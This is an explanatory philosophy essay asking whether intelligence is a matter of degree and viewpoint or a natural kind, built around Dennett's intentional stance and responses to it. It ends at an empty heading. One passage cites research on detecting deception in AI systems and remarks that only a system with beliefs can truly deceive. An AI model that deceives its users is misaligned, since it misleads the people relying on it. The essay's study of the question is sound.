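# Is intelligence a matter of degree and viewpoint, or a natural kind?

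## The question and the distinctions it needs

In everyday speech, people call a person, an animal or a machine intelligent if it solves problems, learns, and copes with new situations. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what sort of thing intelligence is. One family of views draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of the "intentional stance". On these views, calling a system intelligent is a judgement of degree, justified by how well it helps an observer predict what the system will do, and borderline cases do not have to be settled. The opposing view holds that intelligence is a real kind of thing with its own causes and boundary, which research could find in roughly the way that chemists found what separates gold from other yellow metals.

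Suppose that a firm asks a language-model agent to fix a fault in its payroll software. The agent is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can use tools to open files, run code and read the results. Over an afternoon it traces the fault to a rounding error, tries two repairs that fail, finds a third that works and writes a clear account of it. It also cites a company rule that does not exist, and when someone gives it the same problem with the columns renamed, it goes wrong at the first step. An accountant and a programmer, who both know how such programs work, read the full record and agree on what the agent did at each step, but the accountant calls it intelligent and the programmer disagrees.

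The accountant and the programmer may disagree about something the record leaves out. It shows what the agent did, but the programmer may suspect that the agent's internal process is the wrong kind, and examining that process could settle the matter. Or they may agree on how capable the agent is but disagree on how capable a thing must be to count as intelligent. They may want the verdict for different purposes, since the accountant has to decide what work to hand over and the programmer has to guess what will break. Or they may have different abilities in mind, with the accountant thinking of the repair and the programmer of the renamed columns.

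### Degrees, observers, and one thing or many

Three questions underlie these diagnoses, and writers on intelligence often confuse them with one another. Does intelligence come in degrees, or is there a sharp boundary between having it and lacking it? Does it depend on an observer? Is it one thing or many?

A property is graded if things can have more or less of it, though some things may not have it at all. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle treat intelligence this way. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, with degrees ranging from dismal performance to the best possible. A rock has no potential to play tennis, so it falls below the scale rather than counting as a very bad player.

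A property is observer-relative if there is no answer to whether something has it until we specify an observer and that observer's purposes, knowledge and computing limits. The observer need not be a person. In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, the mathematician Frosini (2008) defines intelligence only relative to a given observer. His main example is a contest between virtual robots, where the observer is the referee routine that determines which robots are still alive.

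Two other kinds of dependence look similar. First, people need a thermometer to find out the temperature of water, but the water has that temperature whether or not anyone measures it. Second, a property may depend on a thing's surroundings without depending on who is observing it. Barack and Jaegle hold that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include other agents, language and tools. They compare it to a battery, a wire and a socket, which together have the disposition to light a bulb. If any one of them is removed, the others cannot light it, whoever is looking. On their view, the payroll agent's failure with renamed columns may show that the ability belonged to the agent and the original spreadsheet jointly. That would be true regardless of an observer's purposes.

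They also argue that intelligence is many things, each particular to a task, and that no single scale ranks all agents. Researchers in AI and psychology usually assume one general capacity that an individual has more or less of. If there are instead many abilities, the accountant and the programmer could both be correct, each about a different one. The number of abilities is a separate question from the other two, because there could be a dozen abilities, each a matter of degree and independent of any observer.

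The questions about degrees and about observers are also independent of each other, and ordinary examples fill all four combinations.

| | Holds whoever is looking | Depends on an observer or a convention |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in degrees | Temperature | Being a weed |
| Has a sharp edge | Being a particular chemical element | Legal adulthood |

Water at 60 degrees is hotter than water at 40 for everybody. An atom with 79 protons is gold, an atom with 78 is platinum, and there is nothing in between. A weed is a plant that grows where somebody does not want it, so a poppy may annoy a wheat farmer, a little or a lot, and please a gardener. Legal adulthood has an exact boundary because a legislature set one. A person's rights change on a certain birthday although nothing in the person does, and the legislature could have picked another birthday.

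A property can be graded without being observer-relative, as temperature is. The two are easy to confuse because we also use the yes-or-no word "hot", and its cut-off depends on people's purposes. A bath at 45°C is hot, but an oven at 45°C is cold. If intelligence resembles temperature, the accountant and the programmer may agree on how much of it an agent has and disagree only about how much counts as "intelligent". Studying the agent further would not settle that disagreement, even though the amount would be as real as heat.

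Legal adulthood depends entirely on people, but a barman who takes a seventeen-year-old for an adult is still wrong. So calling a property observer-relative does not by itself mean that all opinions about it are equally good. Whether they are depends on whether the property is relative to whoever happens to be looking or to a fixed standard.

### Borderline cases and natural kinds

A borderline case of intelligence is a system that is neither clearly intelligent nor clearly unintelligent, even when all the facts are known. The standard example of a borderline case is a man 1.8 metres tall. Neither measuring him nor analysing the word "tall" will settle whether he is tall, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases "inquiry resistant". It adds that there is usually no clear point where the borderline cases begin.

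Most cases that people call borderline are less extreme than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not by looking at him. Another method might settle the matter, and his mother could try working out his body mass. The payroll agent may be like the boy, if examining its inner workings would settle the question, or like the man, if there would be no right answer even when the accountant and the programmer knew everything about it. Nobody can tell which from its behaviour alone, and the two families of views differ over what to expect.

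People can reach different verdicts without disagreeing about the facts. A graph in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry models "tall" with a threshold that varies randomly along a bell curve, with a mean of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. A man of height *h* then counts as tall with probability Φ((*h* − 180)/5), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 50 per cent at 180 centimetres, about 84 per cent at 185 and about 98 per cent at 190. If the threshold varies from speaker to speaker, people who agree on a man's height will split evenly over whether he is tall at 180 centimetres, but almost all will call him tall at 190.

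A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the causal structure of the world, so what we learn about some members can be expected to hold for others. *Natural Kinds* (Brzović 2018) contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". Gold has an atomic structure that accounts for its colour and malleability, and anyone who identifies a lump as gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids. "Footwear under $100" reflects a shopper's budget and very little about shoes. Such kinds are conventional, meaning that people rather than nature fix their boundaries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry puts the contrast.

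"Natural" describes the grouping, not where its members come from. An element that chemists synthesise in a laboratory is as much a natural kind as any other. So the fact that engineers built the payroll agent is no reason to exclude it from a natural kind that also contains people.

Philosophers disagree about whether natural kinds must have sharp boundaries. Essentialists hold that all and only the members of a kind share some defining property, and they conclude that there can be no gradual transition between kinds. Brzović reports that many authors find this too demanding, because it would exclude much of biology and psychology. Biological species are the usual counterexample. Sunflowers share a broad set of features, which common ancestry and interbreeding keep together (philosophers call such a set a property cluster), so a gardener can learn from one sunflower how to grow the next.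 Yet when one species slowly gives rise to another, there need not be a first generation of the new species. Intelligence could therefore be a natural kind even if the payroll agent is a borderline case.

Purposes can also influence how we classify things without making membership in a class depend on the observer. Biologists who study ancestry sort organisms into species, while biologists who study ecosystems may group fungi, worms and some bacteria together because they all feed on decaying matter. The biologists choose the grouping that suits their interests, but whether a given worm feeds on decaying matter doesn't depend on those interests.

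### Turing's remark of 1948

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the observer's role in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that the extent to which we regard a thing as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in it. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has discovered the rules it follows, does not.

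Turing described a small experiment in which a poor chess player exchanges moves with someone in another room. The opponent is either another poor player or a person operating a "paper machine", which means following a written chess routine with pencil and paper. The player may find it hard to tell which he is facing, and Turing said he had tried something similar. In 1950 he extended the game from chess to conversation on almost any subject. In this version, called the imitation game or Turing test, an interrogator types questions to a hidden human and a hidden computer and has to say which is which.

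The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *The Turing Test* compares three ways philosophers have read the test. On the behaviourist reading, to think is simply to behave as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence that the machine has the right processes inside. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, rejects both in favour of a third reading, based on the interrogator's response. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) argues that the game measures this response, and that a behaviourist would have no reason to design it that way when a list of tasks would do. She takes "emotional concept" to mean what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one tied to human responses under specified conditions. The usual example is colour. On a response-dependent theory,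 a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal viewers in normal light. On the same kind of theory, a thing is intelligent if and only if suitable observers, in normal conditions, would judge it so.

The theory is empty if "suitable" just means "whoever judges correctly", so the observers and conditions need an independent description. Proudfoot takes one from the rules of Turing's imitation game. On this account, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent in unrestricted conversation to an average interrogator who is not an expert on machines. The restriction to the actual world excludes imaginary devices such as an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Meeting the criterion is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail.

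Critics complain that this makes intelligence subjective. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot grants that it does if "objective" means independent of all minds. But she argues that the judgements can still be free of personal bias, because the game hides the machine and pairs it with a human. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will tend to see one in both. Turing also thought it absurd to settle the question by public opinion, as in a Gallup poll. On this reading, intelligence depends on a fixed standard observer, and individuals can get it wrong. The accountant and the programmer do not qualify as judges, because they know too much about such machines and neither encountered the agent in a blind comparison.

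The British philosopher Michael Wheeler agrees that Turing's view was response-dependent but thinks that Proudfoot has picked the wrong variety. On the model that Wheeler (2020) calls "transparency" in *Deceptive Appearances*, having the property is nothing more than producing the response. On the "reference-fixing" model, the response only points to something further. People first picked out water as the wet, colourless, tasteless stuff, but whether a sample is water depends on its chemistry, H2O. If intelligence works in the same way, we use our reactions to pick out intelligent things, but some underlying nature, perhaps a type of computation, determines which things are intelligent. Examining the payroll agent's internal workings would therefore be irrelevant to whether it is intelligent on the transparency model, but could settle the question on the reference-fixing model.

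It is hard to tell from so few lines which of them is right about Turing. His sentence is about how far people *regard* a thing as intelligent. Wheeler arrives at response-dependence by reading "regard" as "rightly regard", but Turing did not write "rightly". Peter Millican, whom Proudfoot answers, reads the passage as a warning against prejudice. Wheeler's distinction is useful whatever Turing meant, because it shows that one can start from observers' reactions and still conclude that intelligence is a natural kind.

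In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) propose that a system understands language under given conditions if and only if an average observer's confidence in its understanding exceeds a threshold, given the test results. They leave it to the people with a stake in the test to define understanding for their purposes. Under this proposal, the observer's confidence comes in degrees, but understanding itself could still be all or nothing.

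### Intelligence, agency and belief

Four good test cases are a thermostat, a chess program, a language-model agent like the one in the payroll office, and a person. They cover the range of opinion, since almost everyone denies that the thermostat is intelligent, almost everyone agrees that the person is, and opinion on the other two falls in between. They also help to distinguish intelligence from two related concepts.

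Agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A thermostat has a little of it, since it brings a room back to a set temperature after someone opens a window, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. A language model without tools may answer examination questions in law and chemistry, yet it steers only the next line of text. A chess program steers very well on the board and can do nothing else. Whether it is intelligent depends largely on whether one's definition of intelligence includes breadth.

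A belief is a state that represents how things are and helps to guide what its holder does. A person too ill to move still has thousands of beliefs but almost no power to affect anything. Two people can agree that a chess program wins, and that it moves its queen whenever an opponent attacks it, and still disagree about whether it believes its queen is in danger.

Much of the literature is about agency or belief, and only by extension about intelligence. Dennett's best-known claim, which Wheeler quotes, is that to be a "true believer" just is to be a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by attributing psychological states to it. Wheeler finds it tempting to count this as a response-dependence theory. If it is one, and it is correct, then whether the chess program has beliefs depends in part on observers and what they can predict. But the number of games the program wins against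 a given opponent would be the same for every observer, and on Barack and Jaegle's definition, which doesn't mention belief, intelligence consists in success at tasks. Extending a conclusion about belief to intelligence therefore requires a further premise connecting the two, for instance that nothing could succeed at a wide range of tasks without having beliefs.

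## How Dennett's intentional stance yields a verdict

Dennett's theory starts from the practical problem of predicting what a thing will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett distinguished three ways to do this, which he called stances, and illustrated them with a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. In principle, someone could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the energy of each input through every circuit, but this would take far too much work to be practical. People mostly take the physical stance toward a computer when it breaks down, as when they predict that it won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

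From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone with a copy of the chess program could find the computer's move by following the program's instructions line by line.

When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent, credit it with information and goals, and ask what such an agent would do. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program. A human opponent therefore did best to look for the most rational move and expect the machine to make it. Dennett took the technical term "intentional" from the philosopher Franz Brentano. It refers to the way beliefs and desires are *about* something,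 and does not mean "deliberate".

### Prediction, step by step

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, laid out the steps of the intentional stance. First we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Then we work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, these are all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A guest at a party could learn what proportion of the others wear glasses, but we wouldn't normally credit her with a belief about it, because she has no reason to care. Next we work out which desires it ought to have. For people, the basic list includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and we add whatever they take to be the best means to those ends. Finally, we predict that the agent will act to satisfy its desires in light of its beliefs.

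False beliefs need a special explanation. A man who hallucinates a snake on the next barstool may believe it is there, but he reaches that belief with the help of many true ones, such as that he is sitting in a bar a yard from that stool.

Suppose a player attacks a chess program's queen with a knight. He credits the program with knowing the rules and the position of every piece, and with wanting to win and to keep its valuable pieces. He therefore expects it to move the queen, take the knight or make a bigger threat elsewhere, though he may not be able to say which. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves. Working through the program's code by hand would give the exact move, but only a computer can do that calculation in a reasonable time. So the player accepts some errors to get an answer in seconds.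 If the program turns out to have a weakness, such as giving up too much to win a pawn, he lowers his estimate of its rationality and adjusts his predictions.

The same steps take almost no effort with a thermostat. We assume it believes the room is below 20 degrees and wants the room to be at 20, so we predict that it will turn on the boiler, and we will nearly always be right. But anyone who knows that the device closes a switch below 20 degrees can make the same prediction just as easily from the design stance, so attributing beliefs to it adds little.

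For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He anticipated the objection that this makes everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because the strategy has to give us predictions we did not already have. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

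### Why the pattern is not a fiction

One could accept all this and still think beliefs are convenient fictions. Dennett's early writing encouraged that reading by describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. *Real Patterns* explains why a description we adopt for convenience can still be true of something real.

Dennett began with six small pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A computer program printed the same design in each, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form a row of black bars, and then added random errors. In the version of the article that Bedau and Humphreys reprinted, the error rates were 1, 10, 25, 25, 33 and 50 per cent. The bars are easy to see at 1 per cent and invisible at 50.

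Any such picture can be transmitted exactly by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). If the picture has a pattern, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett took this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

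The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose that stating the rule takes 50 bits. At an error rate of 1 per cent there are about 9 exceptions, and picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the whole message needs about 140 bits instead of 900. At 10 per cent there are about 90 exceptions, and listing them one by one would take 900 bits on its own. A better code is available, however. According to information theory, if each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the best code needs on average about *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per dot to record the errors. Adding the 50 bits for the rule gives these totals:

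| Error rate | Expected exceptions | Bits if each exception is listed | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 140 | 123 |
| 10% | 90 | 950 | 472 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,300 | 780 |
| 33% | 297 | 3,020 | 873 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,550 | 950 |

With the best code, mentioning the bars shortens the description at every error rate except 50 per cent, where it makes the message longer. The saving shrinks gradually as the errors increase. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse ran a similar test on a checkerboard image, which the website Geometry Matters reproduces. Six versions with increasing noise each took up 65 kilobytes before compression and 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes after it. So a pattern can be present to a greater or lesser degree, and that degree does not depend on anyone's opinion.

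A general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and those names would be 900 bits long, so calling the pictures A to F and sending a single letter doesn't count as a shorter description. Dennett held that a pattern exists if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If we converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, most people would see only gibberish, while a creature with different senses might see the bars at once.

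Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to connect patterns of dots with beliefs. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays the same if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the next state perfectly. Some patterns, called "gliders", travel across the grid, and gliders and similar patterns can in principle be combined into a general-purpose computer, which could then run a chess program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about ten trillion cells and need a screen three kilometres across to display it.

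An observer who did not know that the grid contained a chess-playing machine would see a faint haze. They would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks to predict its future. An observer who did know could predict it by working out White's best move. The example is useful because nothing in the grid is hidden and predictions from the physical stance are always correct. Yet the physical description leaves out a much shorter one, which is accurate unless the chess program plays badly or stray cells drift in and wreck the machine.

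The observer does get a choice, though. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich. If they apply these methods to a person named Ella, both may predict her well overall yet disagree about an important decision of hers. Whoever is wrong can dismiss the error as noise, just as the other did when he mispredicted what she would order at dinner. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is really Ella's, and that choosing between the patterns would be "up to the observer".

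Dennett called his position mild realism, so the term "observer-relative" fits the choice of stance better than it fits the pattern the stance picks out. An observer chooses a stance based on what they want to know, how much error they can tolerate and how much calculation they can do, but how well each stance would work does not depend on these things. In 1971 Dennett had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he admitted that his wording had invited a more radical reading, in which the same creature is a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, and he rejected that reading.

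Dennett's realism was mild because he did not require a matching structure inside the head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if the brain contained something like sentences, which our everyday talk of belief picks out imprecisely. In 1981 Dennett thought that some loose version of this would probably prove true of people, but that the pattern in their behaviour was real either way.

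Philosophers have since questioned whether compression is the right test. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts that compressible data contain a pattern but argues that data science practice undermines Dennett's inference from compressibility to the reality of high-level models. Manolo Martínez and a co-author keep the link between compressibility and reality but restate it using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data given another. Dennett's own argument has a gap because nobody has counted the bits needed to describe a human being's behaviour, as one can for 900 dots. His claim that beliefs compress behaviour therefore rests on how easily we predict one another. That evidence is strong for people but much weaker for an unfamiliar machine.

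### Borderline cases and a continuum of influence

Dennett used the thermostat to show how belief could come in degrees. The simple device hardly has beliefs about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it a camera that recognises shivering people and a microphone so that the occupants can complain. They could also add enough geography for it to expect cold weather if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and let it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job without rebuilding it, and connects its inner states more closely with its particular room and boiler. Eventually it is natural to say that it has beliefs about them, though Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which these beliefs began.

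If an engineer already knows what the device with the camera but no microphone can detect, what it can do and how well each stance predicts it, then on Dennett's view she has nothing further to discover about whether it *really* believes that the room is cold. The device is a borderline case, like the man who is 1.8 metres tall. In later work, Dennett used the word "sorta" for such cases. We can say that a simple device sorta believes that the room is cold, and then describe what it does.

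The intentional stance also gives no stable answer about what self-deceived people believe, since they seem both to believe a thing and not to believe it. Dennett compared describing their beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. He held that there is no fact about exactly what such a person believes, but that the stance's failure in these cases is an objective fact.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Dennett's scale reached too far down. He proposed that we should speak of beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe this behavior without mentioning what the creature wants, because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement. Another animal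 might dig, climb, chase and wait in response to all sorts of sights and smells. These episodes share only that each was likely to bring it food, so we need the idea of getting food to describe what it does. Bennett agreed that the justification for such talk comes in degrees, but held that some things, including the thermostat, don't belong on the scale at all. Barack and Jaegle say the same about rocks and tennis. Bennett's condition seems an improvement, because it still allows for borderline cases and explains why almost everyone resists attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat.

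Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, extended Dennett's approach to cells, tissues and machines, first in a 2020 essay with Dennett and then in a longer 2022 paper. Levin arranges systems along what he calls an axis of persuadability, according to what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone must alter its parts. For a thermostat, changing the set temperature is enough. A trainer can change a dog's behaviour with rewards, without knowing anything about its neurons, and a good argument may be enough to change a person's. Levin treats a system's place on this axis as an experimental question, answered by trying the different methods and seeing which works with the least effort.

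This gives the stance a practical test in addition to prediction, and it explains why Levin sees no need to decide whether a tissue "really" has goals. AI systems are harder to place on the axis. A user can change what the payroll agent does by giving it a reason, which puts it near the human end. But an irrelevant phrase may change its behaviour just as much, and developers can also edit its parameters directly. When several methods work on the same system, we need to know how selectively each one works. A system that responds to good arguments and ignores bad ones belongs closer to the human end than one that responds to both.

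### The Martian

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett with a thought experiment. Suppose some Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They need neither the design stance nor the intentional stance, and we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. It seems to follow that we have no beliefs from their point of view, and so that whether we have beliefs depends on who is looking.

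Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. The market would have responded the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if a different broker had placed it. If the Martians don't see what all these orders have in common, they have missed a real pattern.

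Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating the path of every vehicle along the way. The human's prediction looks like magic to the Martian because the human had so little information.

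A critic could answer that a sufficiently powerful Martian would also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used a different finger, and so would miss nothing. That seems right, but it does not harm Dennett's position, because the Martian would then have all the data needed to find the pattern, and the short description would exist whether or not the Martian had any use for it. The story does show that needing the intentional stance is a poor criterion of belief, because the need disappears as the observer's computing power grows.

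### Searle and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle objected that successful prediction shows only that a system behaves *as if* it had beliefs and desires. After a dry week, we may say that a lawn is thirsty and correctly predict that it will turn brown, but the lawn doesn't want anything. A thirsty person wants water, whether or not other people find it useful to say so. Searle called the person's intentionality intrinsic and thought that brains produce it through their particular causal powers.

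Dennett denied that people have intrinsic intentionality either. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), as Bennett reports, he argued that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and that an animal has them only because of what its features were naturally selected for. People are also products of natural selection, so in his view their intentionality is as derivative as the machine's.

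Bennett agreed with part of this reply. He accepted that what an animal believes depends on how it is connected to its surroundings, so nobody could work out its beliefs by examining the animal alone. But he doubted that beliefs must come from a designer or from evolution. People credited each other with beliefs for centuries before anybody had thought of natural selection, and they could do so correctly without knowing how people came to exist.

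Bennett's condition gives Dennett a better answer to the lawn example. "It is thirsty" covers one simple regularity, that dry grass turns brown. A thirsty person may walk to a tap, buy a drink, ask a stranger for water or melt some snow, and only the desire for water connects these actions. So there is a real difference between the lawn and the person, even without anything intrinsic. This would not have persuaded Searle, because a machine could in principle show the whole human pattern without having the causal powers of a brain. The most famous imaginary example is an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. The disagreement is over whether "belief" names the pattern or something that usually lies behind it, and more successful predictions could not settle that.

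### Stich and irrationality

Stephen Stich (2011) attacked the assumption of rationality in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published three decades earlier. He describes a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over two cents too little in change. Most of us would assume that the boy isn't good at sums yet. But on the intentional stance as Dennett described it in 1971, we should first look for an unusual belief or desire. Perhaps the boy thinks that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or he wants to cheat. Likewise, an astronaut may see an asteroid through the window and forget to allow for its gravity. If only an ideally rational system can have beliefs, we can't describe such mistakes, because an ideally rational system never makes them.

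Dennett sometimes appealed to evolution here, arguing that natural selection tends to produce creatures that believe what they ought to. Stich answered that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once after eating a food, and then avoids every food that looks like it, will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer because of them.

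Dennett gives the better reply in *True Believers*, where he treats perfect rationality as a starting point that we revise downward as circumstances require. An agent has to be rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter to what it is doing, as the boy at the stand is. This answers the charge that the stance makes mistakes impossible to describe, but it does not explain how we know which revisions to make. We expect a child to make mistakes in subtraction but not to forget his own name, and we know this from experience with children because no theory of rationality could tell us. Dennett admitted that irrationality raised "knotty problems" and set them aside. The intentional stance therefore works best on systems whose typical errors we already know, which makes language models a hard test for it.

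### Beliefs and goals in language models

Angelou (2024), in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. Developers train these models instead of programming the solution, so there is no readable design to consult, and knowing about graphics chips doesn't help anyone who wants a useful answer. On this account, a model gets its beliefs from its training data and its goal from the task it is given.

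That difference suggests that beliefs will predict a base model's behavior better than goals will. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training to act as an assistant. If a user types "The capital of Australia is", we can predict the next word well from what the training data contain about Australia. It is much harder to say what the model wants, since it will continue a recipe as a recipe and a quarrel as a quarrel. We could say that it always wants to continue the text plausibly, but that goal is the same for every text, so we would still need to know what recipes and quarrels are like to predict what it will write. Additional training may make goals more useful for prediction, and so may assigning the model a definite job, as the firm did with the payroll agent.

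Even a language model's beliefs are less stable than a person's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a graded version of Dennett's view: the better we can predict a system by treating it as an agent with a certain belief, the more fully it has that belief. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. But a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Someone who reads a false statement from a model may be unable to tell whether it has a false belief, is playing a character or is pursuing some other aim. This matters for work on deception because a system without beliefs cannot really deceive anyone.

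*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) investigates the issue experimentally. It starts from Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) definition of interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". The study formalises what it would mean for a model to act on a belief and compares ways to measure such beliefs. The probabilities that models state when asked were relatively good measures, especially for highly capable models. This is evidence that attributing beliefs to these systems through the intentional stance is more than a figure of speech. The finding does not settle how good the predictions must be to count as "sufficiently well", and Dennett would not expect a precise answer.

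*AI and World Models* (2026) objects that people's instinct to see a mind in anything that can converse with them is dangerous, because it leads them to credit language models with feelings and even consciousness. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but Dennett's test is how well the stance predicts behavior. A more direct objection, from a reader's comment on Angelou's essay, is that language models still have what Dennett would call "shocking gaps", where they invent things and predictions from the intentional stance fail. The payroll agent's imaginary company rule is an example. Another comment points out that we use "want" for both thermostats and people without expecting a thermostat to make long-term plans, because we have learned a different version of the stance for each. On that view, people will need to learn a version for language models too, and until they do,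 the stance will predict less well than it could. Both comments predate the current generation of models, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for estimating how common failures are now.

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested saying that a system has "quasi-beliefs" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has beliefs in some fuller sense. Researchers who adopt the term can study this pattern of behaviour without first answering Searle's objection.

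### From belief to intelligence

This does not yet give a verdict on intelligence. Dennett held that a clam that senses danger will not relax its grip on its shell until it is convinced the danger has passed. That makes the clam an intentional system, but few people would call it intelligent. He also warned in 1971 that a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial", because playing chess is all it does.

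Dennett did commit himself to the converse, claiming in *True Believers* that wherever there are intelligent beings, the patterns of belief and desire must be there too. In a note, he considered whether there could be intelligent beings that never communicated, predicted or observed anything, and said he could not see what would lead us to call them intelligent. If he was right, being an intentional system is necessary for intelligence, but the clam shows that it is not sufficient.

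We still need a premise about what else intelligence requires. A natural one is that a system is more intelligent if treating it as rational predicts its behavior well in a wider range of situations, and if behaving as predicted takes more demanding reasoning. This would rank the thermostat lowest, followed by the chess program, the payroll agent and the person. It makes intelligence a matter of degree and leaves borderline cases unsettled, as Dennett's account does for belief. However, the premise is an addition to his theory, and someone who thinks intelligence consists in a particular kind of internal process could reject the premise while accepting everything he wrote about belief.

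The premise also must not make a system's intelligence depend on the observer's ignorance. Turing noticed that we feel less inclined to see intelligence in a thing once we can explain it. If a system's intelligence were the amount of work that the intentional stance saves a particular observer, the payroll agent would become less intelligent as the programmer learned how it worked. Making intelligence depend on the pattern in the agent's behavior avoids this problem, because that pattern stays the same whatever the programmer learns.

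A beginner can't predict the moves of a much better chess program, because he would have to find the best moves himself. Dennett listed this as one way the intentional stance can fail. But the beginner can be very confident that he will lose. So a more intelligent opponent may be harder to predict in its individual actions but easier to predict in its results. Researchers have tried to turn the stance into a measure of intelligence with Bayesian versions that assign probabilities to rival hypotheses about a system. Anyone who builds such a measure has to specify which predictions count and how much computing the observer may use to make them.

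## Formal measures of agency and intelligence, and what they depend on

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They imagined a mechanical observer that receives only a system's inputs and outputs and calculates the probability that the system is an agent. They describe a system as a "device" by listing its response to each input, and as an "agent" by naming a goal and assuming that the system chooses actions to serve it.

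Most systems can be described either as devices or in terms of what they want, and one description is often much shorter than the other. The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without looking ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. Newton's laws are the better description of a falling stone because they explain why it follows a parabola, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

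### Agent or device?

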